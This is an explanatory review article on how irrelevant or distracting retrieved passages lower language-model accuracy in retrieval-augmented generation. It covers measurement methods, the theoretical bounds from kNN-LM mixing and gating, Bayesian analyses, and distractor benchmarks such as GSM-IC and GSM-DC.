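# How irrelevant retrieved context degrades language models, and whether a frozen model's pretrained prior protects it

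## Irrelevant retrieved context and the case for a protective prior

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds text in a collection of documents that resembles the user's question, software adds that text to the prompt, and a language model answers from the combined input. Developers use RAG to give a model recent news, private files, or facts too obscure for it to have learned in training. The search also returns a lot of unhelpful text, and with that text in the prompt, a model sometimes gets a question wrong that it answers correctly without search. Researchers have tried to measure how large this loss of accuracy is, whether it is gradual or sudden, and whether what the model learned in training protects against it.

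### How useless passages get into the prompt

Most systems split their documents into chunks of a few sentences or paragraphs ahead of time. A small neural network converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a question arrives, the network converts it too, and the system fetches the *k* chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. These chunks go into the prompt, usually before the question. *RAGStress* (2026), a benchmark for RAG systems with faulty document collections, retrieves chunks this way with *k* = 5.

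This procedure doesn't check whether a chunk answers the question. It uses closeness of meaning as a proxy for usefulness, but the closest chunks are often not the most useful. A system with a fixed *k* also returns *k* chunks even when only one is useful or the collection holds no answer. *MemFail* (2026), a set of stress tests for the memory stores that some AI assistants keep, gives an example. The store held a note that a woman named Amara writes postcards to her childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The question was whether she would write one from a resort far away. The retriever returned two notes about Amara and postcards, neither of which mentioned the hometown, and the model answered "Maybe" when the correct answer was no.

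In *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022) counted a passage as relevant only if it logically entails an answer to the question. In TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with retrieved passages, they found that many passages containing the answer did not support it. A test that labels passages by matching words will therefore count some passages that don't support the answer as relevant.

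### The model, its prior and what "frozen" means

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and it writes by repeatedly using those probabilities to pick the next token. Pretraining, the long first phase of training, adjusts the weights to improve these predictions on a very large body of text. This also stores a lot of factual knowledge in the weights.

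The model's pretrained prior is the probability P(*a* | *q*; θ) that it gives each possible answer *a* from its weights θ and the question *q* alone. With retrieved context *c*, the model computes P(*a* | *c*, *q*; θ) instead. *How faithful are RAG models?* (2024) uses "prior probability" in much this sense, for a model's confidence in the answer it gives without context.

A frozen model is one whose weights θ stay the same when developers add retrieval to it. The original RAG system was not frozen. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) describes a fine-tuning method, which continues training the pretrained weights for the new use. In *In-Context Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, Ram, Levine and colleagues (2023) instead put documents in front of the input of an unmodified model and still got large gains in predicting text. This helps people who can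 reach a model only through a company's interface and cannot change its weights. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), most agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps) run on frozen models because of cost and complexity, so all adaptation has to come through the input. Commercial chat models are trained further after pretraining, so "pretrained" describes their prior only loosely, but they still count as frozen if nobody then changes their weights for retrieval.

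### Four kinds of retrieved text

*Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) includes the question "Who is playing Jason on General Hospital?", about an American soap opera. Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, answered correctly without retrieval (Steve Burton) but incorrectly after a search returned a passage about a different actor. The topical distractor below paraphrases that passage, and the other three are made up for comparison.

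| Kind of passage | Example | Bearing on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Steve Burton plays Jason on General Hospital. | Contains the correct answer |
| Random | Norman art survives in Britain mainly as stonework. | None, and no connection with the question |
| Topical distractor | Jason Gerhardt is an American actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. | None, though the subject and a name match |
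| Misleading | Jason Gerhardt plays Jason on General Hospital. | States a wrong answer |

Random passages and topical distractors make up irrelevant context, since neither gives evidence about who plays Jason. In practice, a distractor can be hard to tell from a misleading passage, because a hurried reader could take the sentence about Gerhardt for an answer.

Papers label these kinds of context differently, so comparing their results without checking the actual passages can easily mislead. Li and colleagues call random passages "easy" irrelevant context and topical distractors "hard" irrelevant context. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses the capital of Germany as its running question. It reserves "irrelevant" for sentences like "Computers are useful", and uses "random" for a stray word such as "Calculator" and "related" for the statement that the capital of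 France is Paris.

### Measuring the loss

Every measure starts from the no-context baseline, the model's score on the same questions with nothing retrieved. Distraction is a drop in performance caused by context that contains no evidence. If a random passage pushes a gold one out of the prompt, the model loses evidence and may also be distracted, and the baseline is needed to tell how much of the damage each caused.

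Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with no context. Adding irrelevant passages to the prompts turns 6 right answers wrong and 5 wrong answers right. The score drops by only one point, to 69, which could be mistaken for noise even though 11 answers have flipped. The model now fails 6 of the 70 known questions (the ones it answered correctly without context), or nearly 9%. The 5 improvements are on other questions, so they don't help someone who asked one of those 6.

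Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) give formulas for this in *The Illusion of Robustness*, and report that recent models do show such cancelling flips. For each question *i*, Δᵢ is the chance of a correct answer averaged over several irrelevant contexts, minus the chance with no context. The mean of Δᵢ is the average change, −1% in the invented example. The mean of its absolute value, |Δᵢ|, which they call instability, is 11%. Their "worst-tail degradation" is the average loss among the worst-hit questions, by default the worst tenth. In the example it is 60%, because 6 of the worst 10 questions go from right to wrong and the other 4 don't change.

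Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so some answers change between two runs of an identical prompt. Raw flip counts therefore tend to overstate the effect of added context. Zhang and colleagues resample the no-context answers to estimate how many flips arise from this randomness alone, then subtract that estimate.

How performance falls as more bad context is added also matters. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a gradual decline in mean F1 (overlap with the correct answer), from 0.548 to 0.442, as retrieval noise rose from 10% to 30%. However, the noise replaced retrieved chunks at random, including correct ones, and the rate at which the system found a correct chunk fell from 0.711 to 0.561 over the same range. Both numbers fell by about a fifth, roughly as expected if most of the decline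 in F1 came from lost evidence and little from distraction.

*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) found a sudden drop instead. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, held an F1 of 0.55 to 0.58 until the prompt filled 40% of its maximum length, then fell to about 0.3 before the prompt was half full. The paper calls this drop catastrophic, though it varied the prompt's length rather than its relevance. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025) found a third pattern, an early loss that levels off. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 12% in relative terms after 4,000 tokens of unrelated chat, and had fallen almost no further by 64,000. Telling these patterns apart requires testing several amounts of bad context and a no-context baseline in the same experiment. *RAGStress* does both, with three levels of severity for each kind of corruption.

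These measures can be used to define graceful and catastrophic degradation. Degradation is graceful if the loss is small, grows in proportion to the amount of bad context, and leaves the score near the no-context baseline. It is catastrophic if a small amount of bad context causes a large loss, or if the model starts getting many of its known questions wrong. There is no agreed threshold for "small" or "many". A model could also degrade gracefully on average but catastrophically on known questions, if gains on other questions offset the losses.

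### The argument that the prior protects

There is an appealing case for expecting a frozen model to degrade gracefully at worst. At its strongest it has three premises.

1. The model can already do the task. On a known question, the prior alone puts the correct answer on top.
2. Frozen weights keep that ability intact, because the ability is in the weights and the weights do not change.
3. Text with no evidence about the answer gives no reason to revise it, so the answer should stay where the prior put it.

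If all three hold, the no-context baseline works as a floor. Good passages raise the score above it and useless ones cost nothing.

The argument seems to have no standard statement, and different papers make different parts of it. Levine, Dalmedigos and colleagues (2022) make the most forceful case for freezing in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant Frozen Language Models*, writing that a frozen model "will never suffer forgetfulness, since it remains unchanged". They also used frozen models to read retrieved text, and reported that these matched or beat leading fine-tuned systems on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test. In *Flamingo*, Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues (2022) describe a DeepMind system that handles images by adding trained layers to a frozen language model. When they also trained the language model's own weights, the overall score of a 3-billion-weight version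 fell from 70.7 to 62.7, which they attributed to the model forgetting its pretraining.

The idea that evidence-free text should change nothing has Bayes' rule behind it. For an ideal reasoner,

P(*a* | *c*, *q*) = P(*a* | *q*) × P(*c* | *a*, *q*) / P(*c* | *q*).

If the passage is equally likely to turn up whichever answer is true, the fraction equals one and the prior is unchanged. Li and colleagues come closest to stating this for language models. They rank relevant context above the model's own knowledge, and that knowledge above irrelevant context. For an irrelevant passage, their training target is M′(*c* + *q*) = M(*q*), where M is the pretrained model and M′ is the model after further training. They needed this target because irrelevant passages, especially those on the question's own topic, strongly disturbed the T5 and PaLM models they tested.

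*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* calls it "reasonable to assume" that unrelated chat would not matter, and Zhang and colleagues call this a common assumption, but both test it and report that it fails. An early result did favour it. *On-The-Fly Information Retrieval Augmentation for Language Models* (2020) put passages from a news collection in front of Wikipedia text and found that they hardly changed GPT-2 models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text on average. Because perplexity is an average, it could hide large changes on a few words, just as a score of 69 hides 11 flips.

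Protection may depend on confidence, since *How faithful are RAG models?* found that the more confident a model was in its answer without context, the less likely it was to follow the retrieved text. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) also treats the model's own knowledge as the defence against bad context, but trains the model to use it, which suggests that having the knowledge is not enough. By contrast, Cohen and Lechtenbörger (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, pretrained models on text with the named entities anonymised, so that the models learned fewer facts. They reported relative gains of up to 20–25% over standard models when the retrieved evidence was imperfect. Imperfect evidence includes more than irrelevant text, so the result does not refute the argument, but it is a reason not to assume that more prior knowledge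 means more protection.

### Forgetting and distraction

The argument can conflate two failures with different causes, forgetting and distraction. In forgetting, training changes the weights from θ to θ′, so P(*a* | *q*; θ′) differs from P(*a* | *q*; θ). One can detect it by asking the question without context before and after training. Distraction leaves θ unchanged. P(*a* | *c*, *q*; θ) departs from P(*a* | *q*; θ) for one particular prompt, and deleting the passage restores the old probabilities. The General Hospital case is distraction, because the same Llama-2 weights gave the right answer without the passage and a wrong one with it. Li and colleagues compare the weights to human long-term memory and the activations, the temporary values that a network computes for each input, to working memory. Freezing the weights does not prevent distraction because a retrieved passage acts on the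 activations.

So Levine and colleagues are right about forgetting, but that doesn't mean a frozen model will be unaffected by an irrelevant passage. The eight points that Alayrac and colleagues lost by unfreezing are evidence only about forgetting. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Cheng and colleagues that, across six models, adding context displaced the trained answer in over 60% of cases, whether or not the context was relevant. That figure needs some caution because it is second-hand and hard to square with the small average losses in Zhang and colleagues, but it comes from models that still had their stored knowledge.

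The argument therefore depends entirely on the claim that text containing no evidence does not change the answer. This claim has to be tested, because nothing forces a trained network to follow Bayes' rule. The network must also infer from the text alone that a passage is irrelevant. A model that ignored every passage would never be distracted, but it would be useless for RAG, so Yoran and colleagues define a retrieval-robust model as one whose performance improves with relevant context and is not hurt by irrelevant context. They consider brittleness "somewhat expected" because language models are not trained on retrieved passages. In ordinary writing, the paragraph before a question is usually related to it, so training on such writing gives a model few examples of irrelevant context.

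## Theory: when a prior limits the damage

In one kind of retrieval system, a frozen model's prior provably limits the damage. The model predicts from the preceding text without reading the retrieved text, a separate component predicts from the retrieved text, and the system averages the two predictions.

### Averaging two predictions

An example is the kNN-LM (nearest-neighbour language model), which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues introduced in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019). They ran a trained model once over a large body of text. At each position they stored the vector that the model computed for the preceding words, along with the word that came next. To predict a new word, the system finds the 1,024 stored vectors closest to the current one and turns their next words into a probability distribution, in which closer neighbours count for more. It then mixes this distribution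 with the model's own:

p(*y*) = λ × p_retrieved(*y*) + (1 − λ) × p_model(*y*).

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the retrieved words count. The model's weights don't change. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the best value was λ = 0.25, which lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12.

The worst case follows directly from the formula. Since p_retrieved can't be negative, p(*y*) is at least (1 − λ) × p_model(*y*). The loss on a token is −ln p(*y*), where *y* is the correct token, so

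−ln p(*y*) ≤ −ln p_model(*y*) − ln(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.25, bad retrieval adds at most −ln 0.75, or about 0.29 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), to the loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss, so it can rise by at most one third (a factor of 1/0.75). Even if every lookup had returned useless words, the model's perplexity in this experiment could not have exceeded 24.9.

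This degradation is graceful, and the limit holds for any retrieved text. But it applies to each token separately, so a long answer can lose more. The probability of a ten-token answer could fall to 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, of its original value.

### The top answer can still change

Even when the increase in loss is bounded, the answer users see can change. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.3, and retrieval puts all its weight on the wrong one. With λ = 0.25, the correct answer falls to 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 and the wrong answer rises to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.475, so the wrong answer is now more likely. The loss has grown by 0.29 nats, the most the bound allows.

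To find when a flip is impossible, call the model's two highest probabilities p₁ and p₂. In the worst case, retrieval puts all its weight on the runner-up. The top answer survives if (1 − λ)p₁ > λ + (1 − λ)p₂, which rearranges to

(1 − λ)(p₁ − p₂) > λ.

The margin p₁ − p₂ therefore has to exceed λ/(1 − λ).

| λ | Largest added loss (nats) | Largest rise in perplexity | Margin that rules out a flip |
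|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 11% | above 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 33% | above 0.33 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 100% | none |
| 0.65 | 1.05 | 186% | none |

A margin can't exceed 1, so once λ reaches 0.5, even a completely certain prediction has no protection against the worst case. Yet the λ that works best on average can be higher than that. When Khandelwal and colleagues used a store of books to adapt a model trained on Wikipedia, λ = 0.65 worked best, lowering perplexity on books from 34.84 to 20.47.

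Retrieval will often be less harmful than this worst case, because neighbours that predict different words spread their probability among them. But the kNN-LM cannot lower λ when the neighbours are poor. It scales their weights to add up to one, so 1,024 distant matches get the same total weight as 1,024 close ones.

*KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) reports that mixing methods of this kind lowered perplexity but could make the generated text worse. That fits the gap between average loss and actual output, but it doesn't show that flips caused the worse text.

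### Choosing the weight for each question

One remedy is a gate, which sets λ separately for each question. In *A note on 𝑘-NN gating in RAG*, Biau and Boyer work out the best gate for a simplified system. The system has a frozen model, a memory of labelled examples, and a retriever that takes the *k* examples nearest to the question *x* and counts their labels as votes. A trust weight *w*(*x*), the average of exp(−distance²) over these neighbours, measures how well they fit the question. The weight is close to 1 when the neighbours are near and falls towards 0 as they get further away.

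In the simplest version the gate picks one source or the other, so λ is either 0 or 1. The best rule is to use retrieval only if

ℓ_r(*x*) + ζ(1 − *w*(*x*)) < ℓ_m(*x*),

where ℓ_r and ℓ_m are the expected losses of the retriever and of the model on that question, and ζ ≥ 0 sets the penalty for distant neighbours. This gate gives the floor that the argument for protection promised. It switches to retrieval only when retrieval has the lower expected loss, so on no question is the system's expected loss higher than the model's own.

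However, both expected losses depend on the true probabilities of the answers, which a working system doesn't know. The floor also doesn't fully protect the top answer. Suppose the first of three answers is correct and the model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so it answers correctly. Of 20 close neighbours, nine vote for the first answer and eleven for the second. The retriever gives the correct answer 0.45, so its loss is lower than the model's. The gate therefore chooses retrieval, and the system wrongly picks the second answer.

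Biau and Boyer also tested gating on images of handwritten digits. They replaced the language model with a simple classifier, and made it unreliable by randomly replacing 30% of its training labels. The classifier alone reached an accuracy of 0.933, the retriever alone 0.944, and the gated system 0.954. Falling back on a prior helps less when the prior is itself inaccurate. When they added noise to the test images, the gated system still beat the other two, but its accuracy collapsed too. At one noise level, the classifier scored 0.32, the retriever 0.39 and the gated system 0.44.

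The trust weight measures distance, so wrong labels in the memory don't lower it if their examples are close to the question. Similarly, a gate based on distance alone could reject a random retrieved passage but would tend to trust a misleading one on the right subject. Biau and Boyer present their model as a simplified stand-in and say it does not mirror how modern RAG systems work.

In *C-RAG*, Kang and colleagues (2024) use statistical methods to guarantee an upper limit on how often a system's output will be bad. They prove that this limit is lower for RAG than for the same model without retrieval, provided that the retriever and the model are of "non-trivial" quality. A retriever that returns only irrelevant passages presumably fails that condition, so the proof would not apply to it.

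### The ideal reader of a prompt

In ordinary RAG the model reads the passage together with the question, so there is no separate prediction to average with. The natural standard of comparison is a reader who follows Bayes' rule exactly. With two possible answers, the rule is easiest to use in terms of odds, the probability of the right answer divided by that of the wrong one:

new odds = old odds × P(*c* | right answer, *q*) / P(*c* | wrong answer, *q*).

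The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It equals 1 for an irrelevant passage, so the passage leaves the odds unchanged, no matter how confident the reader already was.

A misleading passage shifts a reader's odds, but a strong enough prior keeps the answer the same. Suppose a reader thinks the sentence "Jason Gerhardt plays Jason on General Hospital" is ten times as likely to appear if Gerhardt has the part as if Steve Burton does. A reader who starts out 95% sure of Burton has odds of 19 to 1. The passage cuts them to 1.9 to 1, or 66%, so the reader still answers Burton. A reader who starts out 60% sure has odds of 1.5 to 1, which fall to 0.15 to 1, or 13%, so the reader switches to Gerhardt. The answer changes when the prior is below 10/11, about 91%. A later section covers how far confidence protects real models from false passages.

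Strong initial confidence in an answer makes an ideal reader harder to mislead, but it doesn't limit how far that confidence can fall. A second, independent passage of the same strength lowers the first reader's confidence from 66% to 16%. In a kNN-LM with λ = 0.25, by contrast, an answer to which the model assigns 95% probability cannot fall below 71%, whatever the search returns. This limit restricts the effect of good evidence equally. Enough evidence can change an ideal reader's mind about any answer, which is desirable when the prior is wrong.

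### Why a trained model can depart from the ideal

The ideal reader ignores an irrelevant passage only because it knows the likelihood ratio is 1. A language model has to estimate the ratio, and small errors matter when the prior is weak. If a reader mistakes a topical distractor for three-to-one evidence against the right answer, a prior of 0.60 becomes a posterior of 0.33 and the reader's answer changes, but a prior of 0.95 becomes 0.86 and the answer stays the same.

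Training pushes a model towards Bayesian predictions, but only for the kind of text it trains on. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* analyses in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. It splits the model's error into the uncertainty that even an ideal Bayesian predictor would have and the "Bayes Gap", the difference between the trained model's predictions and the ideal ones. For a simplified transformer (the type of network behind most language models), the paper proves a limit on the gap that depends on the number and length of the training prompts. However, a gap that is small on average can still be large for prompts that are rare in training, such as a question after an unrelated paragraph.

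Freezing the weights doesn't supply the missing guarantee. The kNN-LM's bound works because p_model appears in the formula as a separate term, which the model computes without the retrieved text. With the passage in the prompt, the model computes only P(*a* | *c*, *q*; θ). The fixed weights determine that number, but nothing in the network keeps it above any particular fraction of P(*a* | *q*; θ). In fact no such floor could hold for every possible passage if the model follows instructions, since a passage could contain an instruction to answer "Paris" to everything. A floor for irrelevant text alone isn't ruled out by this example, but it would have to come from what the model learned, since the architecture doesn't provide one. (The way attention divides its weight among the tokens of a prompt also matters, and a later section derives its effect.)

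Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that retrieved text carries less information about the target as retrieval gets broader. For an ideal reader with unlimited room, the total information can't fall, because adding a passage never removes information that earlier passages gave. The average information per passage can fall, however, and so can the total if the prompt has so little room that new passages push out better ones.

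### A theory of benefit and harm

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, derive the effect of retrieved text from a model of how documents arise. They assume that a hidden "concept", roughly a document's subject and style, shapes each piece of text. The language model infers the concept from its prompt, so its next-token prediction is an average over concepts *z*, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt. One concept, *z*\*, is that of the retrieved passages, and the others represent the model's own knowledge.

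With *n* passages, the derivation gives any other concept *z* a weight relative to *z*\* that contains the factor exp(*v*(*z*)), where approximately

*v*(*z*) = −*n* × [KL(p_R ‖ p(· | *z*)) − KL(p_R ‖ p(· | *z*\*))].

Here p_R is the distribution of the retrieved text, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution predicts text that comes from another. The first KL term, which Xu and colleagues call the benefit, is large when the passages differ from what the model learned in pretraining. The second, which they call the detriment, is large when the model predicts the passages badly even under the passages' own concept. They interpret this as resistance from conflicting knowledge. If the benefit is larger than the detriment, the retrieved concept gains influence, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of passages.

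This suggests how a model could use Bayesian inference and still be distracted. A passage on Norman art is strong evidence that the document is about Norman art, even though it is no evidence about who plays Jason. If neighbouring passages in the training text nearly always share a subject, a model that infers the subject from its whole prompt will shift its predictions towards Norman art. The error would come from assuming that the prompt was put together in the same way as the training text.

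The derivation needs strong assumptions. Text has to follow a hidden Markov model, in which each token depends on an unseen state that changes step by step. Every token must have a probability above some fixed minimum, and clear separators must divide the passages. Several later steps are approximations. What comes out is a rule for judging a single token from two distances:

- D is the distance between the model's prediction with retrieval and the prediction of the retrieved text alone.
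- M is the distance between the model's predictions with and without retrieval.

According to the theory, benefit outweighs detriment when D is smaller than M.

Neither distance takes the truth into account, which is a serious weakness. Suppose the model alone gives Burton a probability of 0.9 and Gerhardt 0.1, the retrieved text gives Gerhardt 1, and the model with retrieval gives Burton 0.1 and Gerhardt 0.9. Adding up the absolute differences, as the theory does, gives D = 0.2 and M = 1.6. The rule counts this as a benefit even though the passage has replaced the right answer, Burton, with a wrong one. The terms measure how strongly the passage pulls on the model, which is a benefit only if the retrieved text is close to the truth.

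Xu and colleagues tested how well the rule could distinguish tokens that retrieval had corrected from tokens that it had spoiled. They measured this by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect rule scores 1. With Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023, the rule scored 0.82 on Wikipedia text and about 0.7 on Natural Questions. With two other small models, OPT-6.7B and Mistral-7B, it scored only 0.58 and 0.59 on Natural Questions. The rule beat the alternatives in their comparison, but its scores with OPT and Mistral aren't far above guessing.

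They also built the rule into a system, Tok-RAG, which runs a frozen model with and without retrieval and chooses between the two wherever their next tokens differ. This makes it a gate with λ equal to 0 or 1 for each token. On TriviaQA with Llama-2-7B, ordinary RAG scored 81.9% when none of the retrieved passages were topical distractors, 67.0% when 80% were, and 43.8% when all were. Most of the drop from 67.0% to 43.8% could reflect the loss of the last useful passage, but the comparison includes no score without retrieval to test this. With only distractors, Tok-RAG scored 53.5%, almost ten points higher than ordinary RAG. Because Tok-RAG can choose only between the model's own tokens with and without retrieval, this gain suggests that the frozen model still had many right answers that the distractors had displaced.

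### Retrieved passages as noisy examples

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation as Noisy In-Context Learning* (Guo, Yao and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the problem enough to calculate the error. Each prompt holds *m* ordinary examples, *n* retrieved examples, and a query. Each example pairs a list of *d* numbers, **x**, with a label *y* = **x**·**β** + noise, where **β** is a hidden rule that differs from prompt to prompt. The inputs, the rule and the noise all follow normal distributions. A retrieved example has an input close to the query's and a label that follows the same rule **β** with its own level of noise. The task is to predict the query's label, and the error is the squared difference between the prediction and the label.

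The model is one layer of linear attention, a stripped-down form of the mechanism in transformers. It predicts

ŷ = **x**_qᵀ W Xᵀ **y**,

where **x**_q is the query and X and **y** hold all the examples. Pretraining sets the matrix W, which then stays fixed apart from a rescaling for the length of the prompt. With no examples at all, the prediction is always zero. The model therefore brings no stored answers from pretraining, only a way of using examples, and nothing in the theory corresponds to a known question. The retrieved examples also all follow the correct rule, so even a bad one is more like a blurred gold passage than a random one.

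When every retrieved example has the same amount of noise, the error above the unavoidable minimum has two parts. Ignoring constant factors, they are at most

- variance: *d m* σ²/(*m* + *n*)² + *d*² *n* σ_r²/(*m* + *n*)²
- bias: ‖**β**‖² × [*d*/*m* + *d*² (*n*/(*m* + *n*))²]

where σ² and σ_r² are the noise in ordinary and retrieved labels. As *n* grows, the variance shrinks towards zero, since noise averages out. The limit on the bias rises and then levels off at a value that more retrieval can't reduce. Retrieved inputs cluster around the query, whereas W suits the widely spread inputs of pretraining, and being frozen it can't adjust. The best number of retrieved examples is small and doesn't grow with *m*. The gain from choosing it well shrinks as 1/*m*².

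The theoretical limits on error are weaker if later results are further from the query and noisier. Guo and colleagues let both the squared distance and the label noise grow as *i*^q for the *i*-th result. The upper limit on the bias grows indefinitely for any *q* above zero, and the upper limit on the variance does so for *q* above ½. In a variant where the label noise stays bounded but large errors become more common with distance, the limit on the bias grows in the same way.

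These are upper limits, so they don't prove that the error itself grows without end. In *Retrieval-Guided Fine-Tuning as Noisy Estimation*, Lad and Hao (2026) prove that under this kind of noise the bias of linear attention does grow as *n*^(2q), even when every example follows the correct rule. They also show that noisy retrieval alone doesn't cause this growth. On the same data, the error of ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a line, keeps falling as *d*/*n*, because the way it combines the examples depends on the examples themselves. The growth comes from linear attention's fixed way of adding examples up, and in simulations it disappeared once they weighted the examples by reliability. *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation* reports something similar for H3, an alternative to attention that can weight examples differently and outperforms linear attention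 in some settings.

This noise model does make the problem easier for least squares, because the inputs spread out as fast as the labels get noisier, so a distant example is about as informative as a near one. Irrelevant passages carry no such information. Real language models also use attention weights that depend on the content of the prompt, so they could in principle discount bad passages, but the theory doesn't show how well they learn to do this.

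Guo and colleagues compared their predictions with results from two language models, ATLAS and RAVEN, on Natural Questions and TriviaQA. When they retrieved solved questions from the training data, accuracy rose at first and later fell, and adding examples stopped helping at about 20 on Natural Questions and 10 on TriviaQA. When they retrieved Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose slowly and was still rising at around 40. They attribute the first pattern to noise that grows with distance and the second to uniform noise. They assigned these noise types after seeing the curves, so the agreement only weakly supports the theory. Both models were also trained to use retrieved text, so the experiment has little bearing on frozen models without such training.

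## Irrelevant text added to problems the model can already solve

The most direct way to test whether irrelevant text changes a frozen model's answers is to add some to a problem the model can already solve. A school arithmetic problem contains every fact needed to solve it, so the extra text can't displace any evidence, and any drop in accuracy is due to distraction. Some researchers do the same with exam and trivia questions, which the model has to answer from its weights.

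This control makes the experiments somewhat less realistic. The added text comes from templates, random webpages or even random letters, not from a search (the next section covers retrieved passages). Some experiments also put the extra sentence inside the problem, where any reader would expect it to matter. These experiments as a whole can show that distraction happens and which questions it affects, but not how much accuracy a working RAG system loses to it.

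### The first tests, on arithmetic

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known early test, GSM-IC (Grade-School Math with Irrelevant Context), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. Each problem in it is one of 100 school maths problems from GSM8K with one irrelevant sentence added. The added sentences came from templates and varied in topic, in whether they mentioned someone connected to a person in the problem, and in the size of their numbers. This produced 58,052 problems, and they tested models on 4,000 of them.

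In one problem, Maria buys soap at $8 a bar, and each bar lasts two months. The question is how much she spends on soap in a year, and the answer is $48. The added sentence is about Maria's neighbour, who buys shampoo and moisturiser every ten months. With it, the model answered $96 under one style of prompt and $960 under another. Both times it used the ten months as if they applied to the soap.

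The main model was code-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. With chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps, it solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. It solved every altered version of only 6% of the original problems. This is a strict measure, because the sample held about 40 versions of each problem. A model that solved 98% of versions, with random failures, would solve all 40 for only 45% of the problems.

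The fall from 95% is also hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues kept only problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved, and chain-of-thought prompting solved only about 60% of a wider GSM8K sample. Some of the 100 problems were probably solved by luck, and any change in wording could have made the model fail them. But luck can't explain why accuracy was 80.7% with off-topic sentences, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% with on-topic ones.

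The model could still solve these problems. When Shi and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each altered problem, at least one was correct for 99.7% of the problems. Accuracy rose from 72.4% to 88.1% when they took the most common answer, and to 77.8% when they instead told the model that it could ignore irrelevant information.

Several similar tests followed, including GSM-NoOp, which comes from *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes another, GSM-Plus, in which useless sentences on the problem's own topic significantly lowered the scores of even larger, more advanced models. *Adaptive Distraction* (2025) used an automated search to find irrelevant but coherent additions that made models fail on four datasets, a weakness it calls Contextual Distraction Vulnerability. Because the search looks for damaging text, its results reflect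 severe cases rather than typical ones.

GSM-IC is now mostly of historical interest. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* that reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, kept high accuracy on GSM-IC even when they reasoned at length.

### Varying the number of distractors

GSM-IC adds only one irrelevant sentence to each problem, so it can't be used to measure how the loss in accuracy grows as distractors are added. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC to control the number of distractors and reasoning steps separately.

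Their software first creates a graph in which each node is a quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. The arrows never form a loop, so there is always an order in which to calculate everything. The software picks a path through the graph as the solution, then adds distractor nodes off the path. Arrows may lead from the path to the distractors but not back, so the distractors can't affect the answer. Templates then turn the graph into sentences, and the software shuffles the distractor sentences in with the rest.

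In one example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many meat markets the Arts Campus has. The solution path is 3, then 3 + 1 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 16. The test does all arithmetic modulo 5 (keeping only the remainder after division by 5), so the answer is 1. One distractor gives the number of supermarkets on a different campus. Another defines the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of the three quantities on the solution path.

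Yang and colleagues score each solution in three ways:

- Step accuracy requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the model has already defined.
- Path accuracy requires the working to include every necessary quantity and no unnecessary ones, even if the arithmetic is wrong.
- Answer accuracy requires only the right final answer.

The paper describes path accuracy as the looser version of step accuracy. A model that calculates one unneeded quantity fails both, even if its answer is right.

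They tested six models on problems of two to five steps with 1 to 15 distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. Accuracy fell steadily as distractors were added. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Answer accuracy also fell but stayed relatively high, which must be partly because there are only five possible answers, so a guess is right about a fifth of the time.

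The loss was larger on longer problems. Yang and colleagues describe the error rate as roughly proportional to *m*^δ, where *m* is the number of distractors, and report that δ for Grok-3-Beta rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones. The second value doesn't match the step accuracies. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply the error rate by 3.8 between 1 and 15 distractors, but Grok's rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4.

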